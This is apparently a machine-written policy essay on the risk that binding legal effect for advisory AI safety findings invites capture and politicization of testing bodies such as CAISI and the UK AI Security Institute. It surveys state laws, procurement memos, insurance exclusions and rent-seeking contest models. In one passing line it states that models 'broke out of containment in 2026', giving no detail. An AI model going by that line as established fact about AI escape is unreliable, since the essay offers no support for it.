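# Giving Advisory AI Safety Findings Automatic Legal Effect: The Risks of Capture and Politicization

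## Advisory findings, binding law and the bodies that test AI

AI safety bodies are organizations that test advanced AI systems, study the risks and publish what they find. Britain founded the first state-backed one in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar bodies. Private and nonprofit groups do the same kind of work. These bodies generally have no power to give orders, so a company that disagrees with a critical report on its model can release the model anyway.

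A legislature, a government buyer or an insurer can attach a legal consequence to a particular advisory finding by writing a separate rule, without changing the body that does the testing. Such a rule is a legal link. It might make people take the finding seriously, but it might also give many of them a reason to pressure whoever writes the finding.

### What the bodies produce and what they can order

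The bodies that test AI mostly produce model evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do (find and exploit a software flaw, for instance) and how easily a user can get past its safeguards. They also write guidance on managing risk and on testing, and some can formally alert an authority about a particular model.

In the United States, AI models are tested by a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 had added "Super Intelligence" to its name and become CAISSI. Most of its published work still carries the name CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier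 AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations. The center has no legal power over developers and cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organization inside a government department. By its own account, it tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers, and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not label any system safe, and that it would take no responsibility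 for release decisions. It cannot compel companies to hand over models, so it relies on them to grant access voluntarily.

The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission describes as an "expert advisory body". The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, and can alert it to a dangerous model. The panel cannot give orders. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to (European Commission, *Article 90*). After models broke out of containment in 2026, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information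 to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

All three are advisory bodies, which issue findings or recommendations but have no power of their own to command anyone. A finding is any output of such a body that a law or contract could attach consequences to, whether a test result, rating, classification, recommendation or standard.

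### Model M

A finding is advisory when the law leaves everyone free to ignore it. It is binding when someone takes on a duty, or gains or loses a legal right, because of it. Others can make an advisory finding binding without changing the powers of the body that issued it.

In a hypothetical case, a testing center much like CAISI examines a model, M, and publishes the finding that "model M gives material help with a cyberattack." Nobody has to do anything when the report is published. The developer can dispute the result, and a bank that uses M can decide whether to keep it. These responses are voluntary, though they can cost the developer money.

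Suppose that three rules were already in force. A federal purchasing rule bars agencies from buying any model about which the center has made such a finding, so a contracting officer strikes M from the list. An insurance policy excludes losses that involve any such model, so a hospital that uses M immediately loses that cover, even though its managers have never heard of the center. A state law lets victims of a cyberattack sue a developer who kept a model on sale after such a finding, and treats the finding as proof that the developer knew of the danger. In the lawsuit, a judge or jury must still decide matters such as whether M helped the attacker and how much harm followed, but the contracting officer has nothing to decide. A finding has automatic effect when the consequence follows from it with no further decision by anyone.

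The testers ran the same tests and wrote the same sentence in both versions of the story. Someone at the center had to choose the word "material", and that choice matters more in one version than in the other.

Actual safety findings leave much to the judgment of whoever turns them into rules. In July 2026, CAISI staff assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose trained weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyber exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models. Yet GLM-5.2 also appeared potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The assessment described safeguards and security overall as "mixed". A purchasing rule requires a yes or a no, so someone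 must decide how much help with an exploit is too much.

The purchasing route is also realistic. NIST lists among the center's projects a memorandum with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, under which CAISI will support AI evaluation at the procurement stage for a program called USAi. Supporting an evaluation is far from imposing a ban, but it does give test results to the people who make purchases.

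### Capture, politicization and their innocent lookalikes

Capture is the steady bending of a body's findings toward the interests of those the findings affect, so one generous report is not enough to show it. In the invented case, the most obvious party to seek it is M's developer, who would like "material" to become "limited". A rival developer has the opposite interest, and an insurer looking for a reason not to pay might share it. Capture can therefore make findings harsher as well as softer.

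Close ties to AI companies may make capture easier, but they are not capture in themselves. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. People learn to test AI systems at places like these. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) addresses the problem by barring panel members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban does not cover a job that an expert hopes to get afterwards, although experts must also declare any interest that might compromise them.

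Politicization means bending a body's findings, membership, agenda or publications toward the aims of officeholders or parties. It can happen without any change to the findings; for example, a minister who has publicly praised M's developer might want the report held back until after an election. Capture and politicization can also occur together, when an officeholder pressures the testers for a company's benefit. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House expressed fears that the executive branch was politicizing decisions and that findings might be muted to suit the technology industry.

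Plenty of influence is harmless or even helpful. Suppose M's developer sends the center logs showing that a faulty test harness counted failed attacks as successes, and the testers rerun the test and withdraw the sentence. The developer got what it wanted by correcting a real error. A fair check for honest persuasion is whether the testers would have made the same change if a stranger with no stake had sent them the same logs.

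Democratic direction is harder to separate from politicization, because elected governments are supposed to tell public bodies what to work on. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the US center in 2025, the US Department of Commerce announced that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Lutnick made this change openly, in general terms and within the department's authority, so it counts as democratic direction even if one dislikes the new mission. Direction becomes politicization when officials go beyond deciding which questions a body takes up and try to influence its answers, or choose questions because of the answers they will produce.

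CAISI combines testing with trade advocacy. NIST's list of its tasks includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Some readers will therefore distrust its tests of Chinese models, but they can check one result against outside work. CAISI staff found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, an American model released in February 2026, and testers at the AI Security Institute in London made the same comparison on their narrow cyber tasks. This agreement offers some reassurance about the cyber result but none about the biology safeguards.

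Lenient findings can also result from error. Testers can fail to draw out what a model is able to do, and the British founding paper already named the underestimation of capabilities as a research problem. Such mistakes make a model look safer than it is, which is also what its developer would want, so a run of lenient findings is weak evidence of capture by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the firms with the most to lose got the most lenient reports, or if the leniency began only after a new rule gave the findings greater consequences.

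### Pressure and its effect

Pressure is any effort to influence a body, whether or not it changes the body's findings. It includes lobbying, threats to a budget, lawsuits, job offers and the withdrawal of access to models. M's developer might spend heavily on attacking the center without changing the sentence. Findings can also change without pressure. The testers might soften the sentence before anyone has contacted them, because they want access to the company's next model.

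That second possibility is real for any body that depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. They do not suggest that the episode changed a finding, or that anyone meant it to, but it showed how quickly others can cut off AISI's access to the models it tests.

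Outsiders can also see pressure on testers more easily than they can see whether the testers gave in to it. Pressure tends to leave letters, court filings and lobbying records. When testers give in, their report usually looks like any other, and nobody can compare it with the one they would otherwise have written.

### Why anyone wants a legal link

The main complaint about the British arrangement is that people can ignore the advice. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, argued that AISI had built world-class technical skill but depended on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group proposed a dedicated regulator with power to compel access and set conditions for release. Giving advisory findings legal effect is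 cheaper because it needs only a rule that refers to findings an existing body already makes, not a new agency.

Legislatures are also too slow to pass a law for each new model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, and NIST published the results on July 17. Four weeks later Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A standing rule that gave testers' findings legal effect would apply to each new model as soon as they had tested it, but even that rule can take years to pass. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister defended voluntary testing while declining to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted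 alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The same objection would apply to some rules that give findings legal effect, if developers preferred to stay away from a country where a bad test result had consequences.

The last reason is expertise, since legislators cannot write a good cyber test into a statute and some tests draw on secrets that only governments hold. The US government already lets one set of specialists both define a threshold and apply it. Under a 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it, and the government then asks participating developers for early access to those models. The consequence is mild because developers take part voluntarily and the government only requests access. Even so, the Federation of American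 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch the agency's errors.

### The worry

Without the three rules, a bad report embarrasses M's developer, and a press release may be enough of a response. With them, one sentence from a handful of testers ends the company's federal sales, drives away customers who need insurance, and helps the people suing it. The developer then has reason to hire experts to challenge the test and lobbyists to question the center's budget. Rivals have reason to push for an adverse finding. An officeholder who wants M off government computers but lacks the votes for a ban may find it easier to pressure the testers for one too.

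The bodies that test AI may be poorly placed to resist political or industry pressure. They were designed as research groups, to inform decisions that others would make and answer for. Regulators usually have lawyers and appeal procedures, and some have leaders whom a minister cannot easily dismiss. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and as of November 2026 it had no permanent director.

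A legal link might bring some of the missing protection with it, since a body whose findings carry consequences can make a better case for money, formal procedure and outside scrutiny. People also pressure bodies whose findings bind no one. The fear is that giving findings legal effect would raise the stakes faster than it strengthened the protections. If the testers then gave in to pressure, agencies would base purchases, and insurers would base prices, on a distorted finding. The government would also lose the honest report on M that it had when the findings were only advisory.

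## The ways a finding can come to bind

Two of the three rules imagined for model M, the purchasing ban and the insurance exclusion, applied automatically once the testers published their finding. Lawmakers have mostly chosen weaker legal effects. A state might require a company to disclose how it uses a standard, or excuse a violation if the company was following a standard. A court can treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, even if no statute mentions the guidance.

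Most of the American examples point to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The framework's Generative AI Profile (2024) applies the guide to systems that produce text, images and other content. The usual alternative is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its use of AI. All three are general guidance, whereas the sentence about M was a verdict on one product.

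### Seven kinds of link

From weakest to strongest, the links are:

1. Evidence of reasonable care. A court may weigh the finding when it decides whether someone was careful enough, and may also give it no weight.
2. Duty to disclose. A company must state publicly how it uses a standard, but it need not use the standard.
3. Duty to consider. A company must take the standard into account when it writes its own rules, and may depart from it for good reason.
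4. Safe harbor. A company that follows a named standard escapes some or all liability. A company that ignores the standard breaks no law by doing so.
5. Presumption of compliance. Courts and regulators must treat a company that follows the standard as having met a separate legal duty, usually until someone proves otherwise.
6. Mandatory adherence. A company must follow the standard, and failing to follow it is itself a violation.
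7. Automatic trigger. A finding about a particular product or company changes someone's legal position as soon as the body makes it.

The order is rough. A company might well prefer a safe harbor to a presumption, because a safe harbor can protect it even if it admits it broke a rule, while a presumption usually helps only until the other side proves the breach. The presumption ranks higher because it makes the standard the working definition of a legal duty. Companies will read the standard to learn what the law requires and may never read the statute.

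Four properties distinguish the links better than their names do. One is whether the effect is automatic. A duty can take effect automatically even when the penalty does not. Suppose a law orders developers to follow "the latest version" of NIST's framework. When NIST issues a new edition, every developer's duties change that day without a vote, but a developer is fined only if a prosecutor sues and a court finds a breach. In M's case, the loss itself was automatic.

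Lawmakers often use incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document part of the law by citing it instead of copying its text. The reference can be static, which fixes one dated version, or dynamic, which follows every later change, so that whoever edits the document also changes the law. Static references go out of date, which is a serious drawback when a new model appears every few weeks.

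Links also differ in whether they impose a burden on a company or give it legal protection. In both cases the company wants a lenient standard, which makes the burden lighter or the protection easier to get. Its customers and the people it might harm would usually want a strict one.

The remaining property is who can stop a finding from taking effect. An intervening decision is a choice that an accountable official or court must make before a finding has legal consequences. Examples are a prosecutor's choice whether to sue over a bad standard and a judge's choice whether to exclude it from evidence.

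| Link | Automatic? | Static or dynamic? | Burden or shield? | Who can stop the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | No | Usually the guidance available at the time of the conduct | Both | Judge or jury |
| Duty to disclose | No | Usually dynamic, since the law names no version | Light burden | The company, by declining the standard and saying so |
| Duty to consider | No | Either | Burden | The company, if it has good reasons; then prosecutor or court |
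| Safe harbor | No | Either | Shield | A court that finds the company fell short of the standard |
| Presumption of compliance | Partly: it arises once the company shows it followed the standard | Either | Shield | Whoever can prove a breach anyway |
| Mandatory adherence | The duty can be; the penalty is not | Either | Burden | Prosecutor or court |
| Automatic trigger | Yes | Usually dynamic, since new findings count at once | Either | Only the body itself, or whoever can change the rule |

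When a finding triggers a legal consequence automatically, a company that wants to avoid that consequence in its own case has only the testers to persuade. Every other way of making a finding binding gives the company a later chance to argue before someone else.

### Guidance as evidence in negligence

In an American negligence case, the person suing must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused harm as a result. Statutes rarely define reasonable care for a new technology, so lawyers present evidence of what careful people in the business do.

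*Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, collects rulings that allow nonbinding guidance as evidence of the standard of care. In a 2012 case against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care." A South Carolina appeals court took a similar view in 2000, after a child was hurt on a school playground, even though the school district had never adopted the national playground safety guidelines that the family wanted the jury to see.

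Suppose a hospital sues M's developer after a cyberattack. The hospital's lawyer could compare the developer's testing records with NIST's guidance and argue that a careful developer would have done more. The developer could cite the same guidance to show that it had done what NIST advised. Jurors could side with either, or decide that the guidance was irrelevant.

The center's report on M, as a test result, would help to show what the developer knew and since when, whereas a general standard helps to show what the developer should have done. The developer's obvious reply is that the test was bad or the testers were biased.

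Guidance can matter even under strict liability, where a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Fryc expects courts to treat harm from AI this way, though they have not settled the point. Most states, but not all, let juries hear about industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective. Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct, but courts have made exceptions when the manufacturer knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn about it.

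This link can form without legislation, and the body that wrote the guidance cannot prevent it. The realistic starting point for a body like CAISI is therefore a weak legal effect rather than none, and a new statute strengthens a link that lawyers could already try to use.

### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these larger developers must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." When he signed the bill, the Governor of California (2025) summarized this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" such standards. The enacted wording is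 looser, and a developer could apparently satisfy it by explaining why it uses none of them.

The same sentence of the statute also requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer writes that it will run certain tests from NIST's guidance before every release, it is legally required to run them, and skipping them can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The developer can withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework with a justification within 30 days. A disclosure requirement can therefore make following the guidance mandatory, but only for companies that commit to something specific, which gives their lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording.

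A less noticed part of the law goes further by allowing federal guidance to become binding. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal document must be at least substantially equivalent to California's requirements and be intended to address catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares that it will use the federal document, meeting it counts as compliance with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates California law.

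California law could thus make nonbinding federal guidance binding on a company. But the state built in three checks. An official must first choose the document, the developer must opt in, and the office must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions, for example because a federal agency has weakened it. The provision covers only incident reports, so it could not give legal effect to a federal finding that a model is safe.

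California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", which determine whom the law covers. These recommendations are only advisory, so the legislature can ignore them.

New York has largely followed California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that large developers must publish how they "handle" incorporating the same three classes of standard. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The department will have broad rulemaking power under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier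 AI Developers* (2026), so the duty could become more demanding without another statute. The firm also warns that federal efforts to limit state AI regulation could threaten both states' laws.

### Colorado's duty to consider, and its repeal

Colorado went further than any other state but later retreated. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. It required most businesses that used such systems to run a risk management program. Fryc describes this requirement as a mandate to follow NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar standard.

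The statute's wording was softer, requiring the program to be "reasonable considering" the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another suitable framework, as well as the business's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. A small lender with one screening tool could have argued that it reasonably did less than NIST recommends. That makes the provision a duty to consider, though a cautious compliance officer might have treated it as a mandate.

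The act added an affirmative defense, which let a company escape liability if it could prove that it qualified. The burden of proof lay on the company, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. The company had to discover and cure its violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and also had to comply with a recognized framework. If it relied on NIST's framework, it had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 as well. The state attorney general could designate other frameworks. "Adversarial testing" and "red teaming" counted only as NIST defined or used those terms, so an edit to a NIST glossary could have changed who qualified for the defense.

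None of this took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the act was due to start, as Morrison Foerster (2026) recounts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not refer to NIST or ISO. It instead requires companies to give notices, keep records and offer people some human review of adverse decisions, and complying with these rules is no defense under other laws. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

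This was delinking, the removal of a legal link so that a finding is advisory again. It also left the details to Colorado's attorney general, who now writes the rules after public notice, written comments and at least one hearing. Companies that want easier rules can lobby an elected official, who has to answer for the result. No one can tell whether the original links would have led them to lobby NIST instead, because the links were removed before anyone could rely on them.

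### The Texas safe harbor

Texas has a safe harbor in force. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) bars liability for a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review process. Only the internal review route mentions NIST, and it requires the defendant to substantially comply with the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or with another recognized framework. Lawyers often describe the safe harbor as a defense for following NIST's framework, but it is narrower than that.

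A company that finds a problem by red-teaming its system therefore doesn't need to follow a NIST framework to be protected by this clause. Following NIST perfectly doesn't earn the clause's protection if the company learns of the violation from the attorney general's letter. The law also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed any standard. According to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the safe harbor sets no deadline for curing the violation.

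Companies have other protections too. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The main prohibitions on private companies, such as those against discrimination and encouraging self-harm, apply only if the company acted with intent. A violation that cannot be fixed carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000, and a continuing violation carries one of up to $40,000 a day.

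The reference is dynamic, so if NIST rewrites the profile, the conditions of the Texas shield change without a vote by the state legislature. This is a realistic possibility, since the White House called in 2025 for a politically motivated revision of the parent framework. But a company that dislikes the new text can switch to another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, and a court would have to decide what counts as one. A company therefore seems unlikely to spend much on lobbying NIST because of this clause.

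### Bills that presume or require conformity

Several bills would give NIST's framework more legal weight. Under Washington's HB 2157, as Fryc describes it, the state would presume that a company complies with the statute if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. An enforcer would then have to show that the company violated the statute despite doing so. The European Union attaches a similar presumption to its harmonized standards.

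New York's S 1169 is an example of mandatory adherence. It would require developers and businesses using AI to implement a risk management policy that conforms with NIST's framework or another standard designated by the state attorney general. If NIST revised its framework badly, the attorney general could designate an alternative for companies to follow. Fryc finds that most other bills don't say who decides which standards qualify. Under those bills, companies would have to guess, and courts would settle the matter years later.

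Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would create safe harbors against product liability suits. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet that includes red-teaming results. Businesses that only use the systems would need a risk management framework based on outside standards. These shields could be worth far more than the Texas one because they would protect against private plaintiffs, who may be numerous and claim large damages. Tying the shields to industry practice would also let the industry help define its own protection.

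All of these bills attach consequences to general standards, so someone must still compare a company's conduct with the standard. None of the state laws and bills described here lets a testing body's verdict on a single model change anyone's legal position by itself.

### Conditions on federal purchases

A government can attach conditions to its own purchases without passing a law that binds the whole industry. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04 on federal purchases of large language models, to carry out a July 2025 executive order against what the order calls "woke AI". The memo requires agencies to include in their contracts the principles that models should be truthful and accurate when users ask for facts, and should be ideologically neutral. Agencies must also obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use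 policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

The memo binds agencies directly and vendors only through their contracts. A company that objects can give up the federal business, but a vendor under contract must follow the principles. If the vendor fails to comply and the agency ends the contract, the executive order makes the vendor liable for the cost of removing the model.

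Under the memo, agency staff judge whether a model meets principles the White House wrote itself, so no outside body's advisory finding or test result is legally binding. This keeps an accountable official involved in the decision, but it also leaves much to judgment, since two agencies could disagree about whether the same answer is neutral.

It is relevant to M because the government needed only one executive order and one memo, with no new act of Congress, to put a condition into contracts across the federal government. A later memo could replace the neutrality principle with a rule against buying any model that has an adverse CAISI finding. If agencies kept the power to grant exceptions, they could still decide whether a finding should block a purchase. Without that power, the rule would be the automatic trigger in the invented case.

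### Insurance terms

So far, insurers have mostly moved to exclude AI in general. The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk business that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management liability policies, which would bar claims arising from almost any use of AI.

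Exclusions like these apply however safe a model is. A hospital that picks a well-tested model loses the same cover as one that picks a bad model, so nobody gains by changing a test result. The policy imagined for M, which excludes only models with an adverse finding, would reward careful buyers, but it would also give people a reason to try to influence the finding.

Some specialist insurance does depend on a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard, AIUC-1, and audits against that standard. Shaping the standard while having a stake in the insurance business creates an obvious conflict of interest, but the incentives are mixed, because lenient audits might attract customers but would also lead to insurance payouts.

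Insurance could also bring back a standard that a legislature has dropped. Colorado's new act voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions to another company, with an exception for some developers whose products customers misuse. But it expressly lets companies insure against such losses. If insurers began requiring a program based on NIST's framework, many Colorado businesses would have to follow a document that their legislature had just removed from the statute.

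### Private contracts that cite a finding

Contracts are a hard case for the definitions because nobody outside the deal has approved the terms. Suppose a hospital's software contract lets the hospital terminate at once if the center makes an adverse finding about M. The clause is a legal link, since the finding gives the hospital a right it did not have before. The clause does not give the finding automatic effect, because the hospital must still choose whether to terminate. But that choice is not an intervening decision, because the hospital is neither a court nor an accountable official and may end the contract simply because it has found a cheaper supplier.

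If a contract says "this agreement ends on publication" instead of "may terminate", the effect becomes automatic. A court might later hear a dispute about the clause, but it would ordinarily decide only whether the contract had ended, not whether ending it was a good idea.

One such clause would hardly matter to the developer, but the same clause copied into thousands of contracts could matter more than a state law and would be harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a statute in a single vote, as Colorado did. Standard contract wording stays in force until each pair of parties agrees to amend it or their contract expires. The testing center might not even know the clauses exist.

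### Standards that companies cannot avoid in practice

A standard can also become unavoidable without anyone making it compulsory. Fryc overstates the law in arguing that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements". The courts Fryc cites admit guidance as evidence but do not treat it as conclusive, Colorado's statute never took effect, and Texas companies can find their violations in ways that do not involve NIST. The claim may still be sound advice for a company's lawyers, because following a well-known framework could cost less than explaining to a jury why the company did not.

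Losing business is different from losing a legal right. If hospitals prefer vendors with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard remains advisory, even though vendors without one lose sales. But once hospitals write the certificate into their contracts, a vendor that lets it lapse may owe damages, because each contract links the certificate to a legal consequence.

A certificate that every customer demands could be worth as much to the vendor as one that a statute requires, and the vendor has similar reasons to want the standard changed. California's legislature, for example, noted that the major AI developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, and it made the practice a duty because reporting was uneven. If lobbying over those frameworks grew afterwards, the new law would be only one possible cause, since the frameworks already mattered commercially. Evidence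 that a legal link increased pressure has to show an increase over the pressure the market was already producing.

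## Why binding effect should raise pressure, premise by premise

The case against legal links has four premises:

1. A legal link raises what a finding is worth to the people it affects.
2. When more depends on a finding, people put more effort into influencing it.
3. Some of that effort succeeds, and changes the body's findings, members, agenda or publications.
4. The damage is greater than whatever the link gained.

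Readers could accept only part of this argument. One reader might expect a body whose findings have automatic legal effect to face more pressure but publish the same reports. Another might expect the pressure to distort the reports slightly and still favor automatic legal effect, because a slightly distorted finding that agencies obey could do more good than an undistorted one they ignore.

### What a finding is worth

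A developer's stake in a finding is the cost of the consequence multiplied by the chance that the consequence follows. Suppose an adverse finding could cost a developer $100 million in federal sales. If agencies acted on the testing center's advice only 4% of the time, the developer's stake would be $4 million. A rule that automatically barred purchases would raise it to $100 million, 25 times as much. If agencies already acted on the advice 80% of the time, the same rule would raise the stake only from $80 million to $100 million.

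Strictly, the amount at stake depends on the difference the finding makes. If there were a 10% chance that agencies would drop M anyway, automatic effect would put $90 million at stake rather than $100 million.

One objection is that people attack influential advice whether or not it binds anyone, and the formula supports this. If officials nearly always take a body's advice, nearly the whole stake depends on its findings before any legislature acts. Commercial losses can also arise without legislation. If a bad report would cost M's developer another $50 million in private sales with or without a link, adding the link would raise the stake for the mostly ignored center from $54 million to $150 million, less than a threefold increase. A link therefore adds most to the stake where a body was easy to ignore.

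Even where automatic effect hardly raises the stakes, it can change whom the developer pressures. When agencies follow advice 80% of the time, an official decides against it in the other 20%, and the developer can lobby that official. Under automatic effect, the developer spends its lobbying money on influencing the testers instead.

Several legal consequences can also be linked to the same finding. In M's case, the purchasing ban, the insurance exclusion and the liability rule all depend on one sentence, and each adds its own cost to what is at stake in that sentence.

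### How stakes turn into spending

Economists often study this kind of struggle with a model from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, the effort people put into winning favors from government instead of producing something. In a Tullock contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. A developer that spends $3 million against opponents who spend $1 million has a 75% chance of winning.

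Suppose the first side has a stake of V and spends x, while the second has a stake of W and spends y. The first side's expected gain is V·x/(x + y) − x. Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to expected winnings, so the first side stops where V·y/(x + y)² = 1. Likewise, the second side stops where W·x/(x + y)² = 1. The two sides therefore spend in proportion to their stakes, with x/y = V/W. Substituting back gives x = V²W/(V + W)² and y = VW²/(V + W)², and the first side wins with probability V/(V + W).

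| Stakes | Spending | First side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 100 and 10 | 8.3 and 0.8 | 91% |
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 50% |
| 4 and 0.4 | 0.33 and 0.03 | 91% |

Suppose a link raises the two sides' stakes from 4 each to 100 and 10. Total spending rises from 2 to about 9. The weaker side's stake more than doubles, yet it spends less than before, because competing with a much more motivated opponent is mostly a waste of money.

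One reason to expect lopsided stakes comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups whose members each have a lot to lose organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. George Stigler applied this to regulation and, as ProMarket (2021) recounts, expected compact groups of producers to beat scattered consumers. M's developer would bear the whole loss of its federal sales. Each person a cyberattack might hurt has a small expected loss, and most of them don't know they are at risk.

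A rival developer could be as well organized as M's developer. In the contest with stakes of 100 on each side, the opposing interests cancel out only in the sense that each side wins half the time. Total spending is 50, far more than when one side dominates, and the testers have to work under pressure from both sides.

The last row of the table is a problem for the argument against links. Multiplying both stakes by 25, from 4 and 0.4 to 100 and 10, multiplies spending by 25 but leaves the odds at 91%. In this model, a link changes the odds only if it raises one side's stake by a larger proportion than the other's. The model is therefore good evidence that links attract pressure, but much weaker evidence that they distort findings.

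These figures assume two sides that each know both stakes, choose their spending without seeing the other's, care only about the average result, never get their money back, and never run short of cash. They also assume that a dollar buys both sides the same influence, which is doubtful when one side built the model under test. If the developer's dollars counted double because its engineers know M best, its chance of winning the 100-and-10 contest would rise from 91% to 95%. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contests in which the sides differ in strength and bargaining power as well as in stakes.

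The share-of-spending rule has some theoretical backing. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the ways of deriving such rules into four types and find that all four can produce this one. But Hirshleifer showed that results change significantly if success depends on the gap between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio. A side that spends nothing against an active opponent is certain to lose under the ratio rule but keeps some chance under a typical gap rule. Real pressure also runs on several fronts at once, such as the finding, the budget and the choice of the next director. According to *Generalized Multidimensional Contests* (2026), contests on several fronts between unequal sides remain understudied. These limits make the 91% figure unreliable as a forecast.

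### Whether the testers give way

The least realistic assumption is that the truth doesn't affect who wins. In Tullock's contest, two sides that spend the same amount win equally often, even if one is plainly wrong. But testers have evidence, and most of them care about it.

A small change to the model allows for this. Suppose the evidence against M is clear, only the developer lobbies, and the center's skilled staff, fixed procedures and secure funding have the same effect as E dollars spent defending the accurate finding. If the developer spends x dollars, its chance of getting the finding changed is x/(x + E). Its best choice is to spend √(VE) − E, or nothing if its stake V is no bigger than E. With protections worth 4, a developer with a stake of 4 spends nothing, while one with a stake of 100 spends 16 and succeeds 80% of the time.

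In this version, the objection that higher stakes bring scrutiny and funding is also partly right. If the center's protections grew from 4 to 100 along with the stake, the developer would go back to spending nothing. Outside scrutiny could supply some of that growth. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe how watchdog groups can use a hearing to alter a rule proposed by a regulator that sides with industry.

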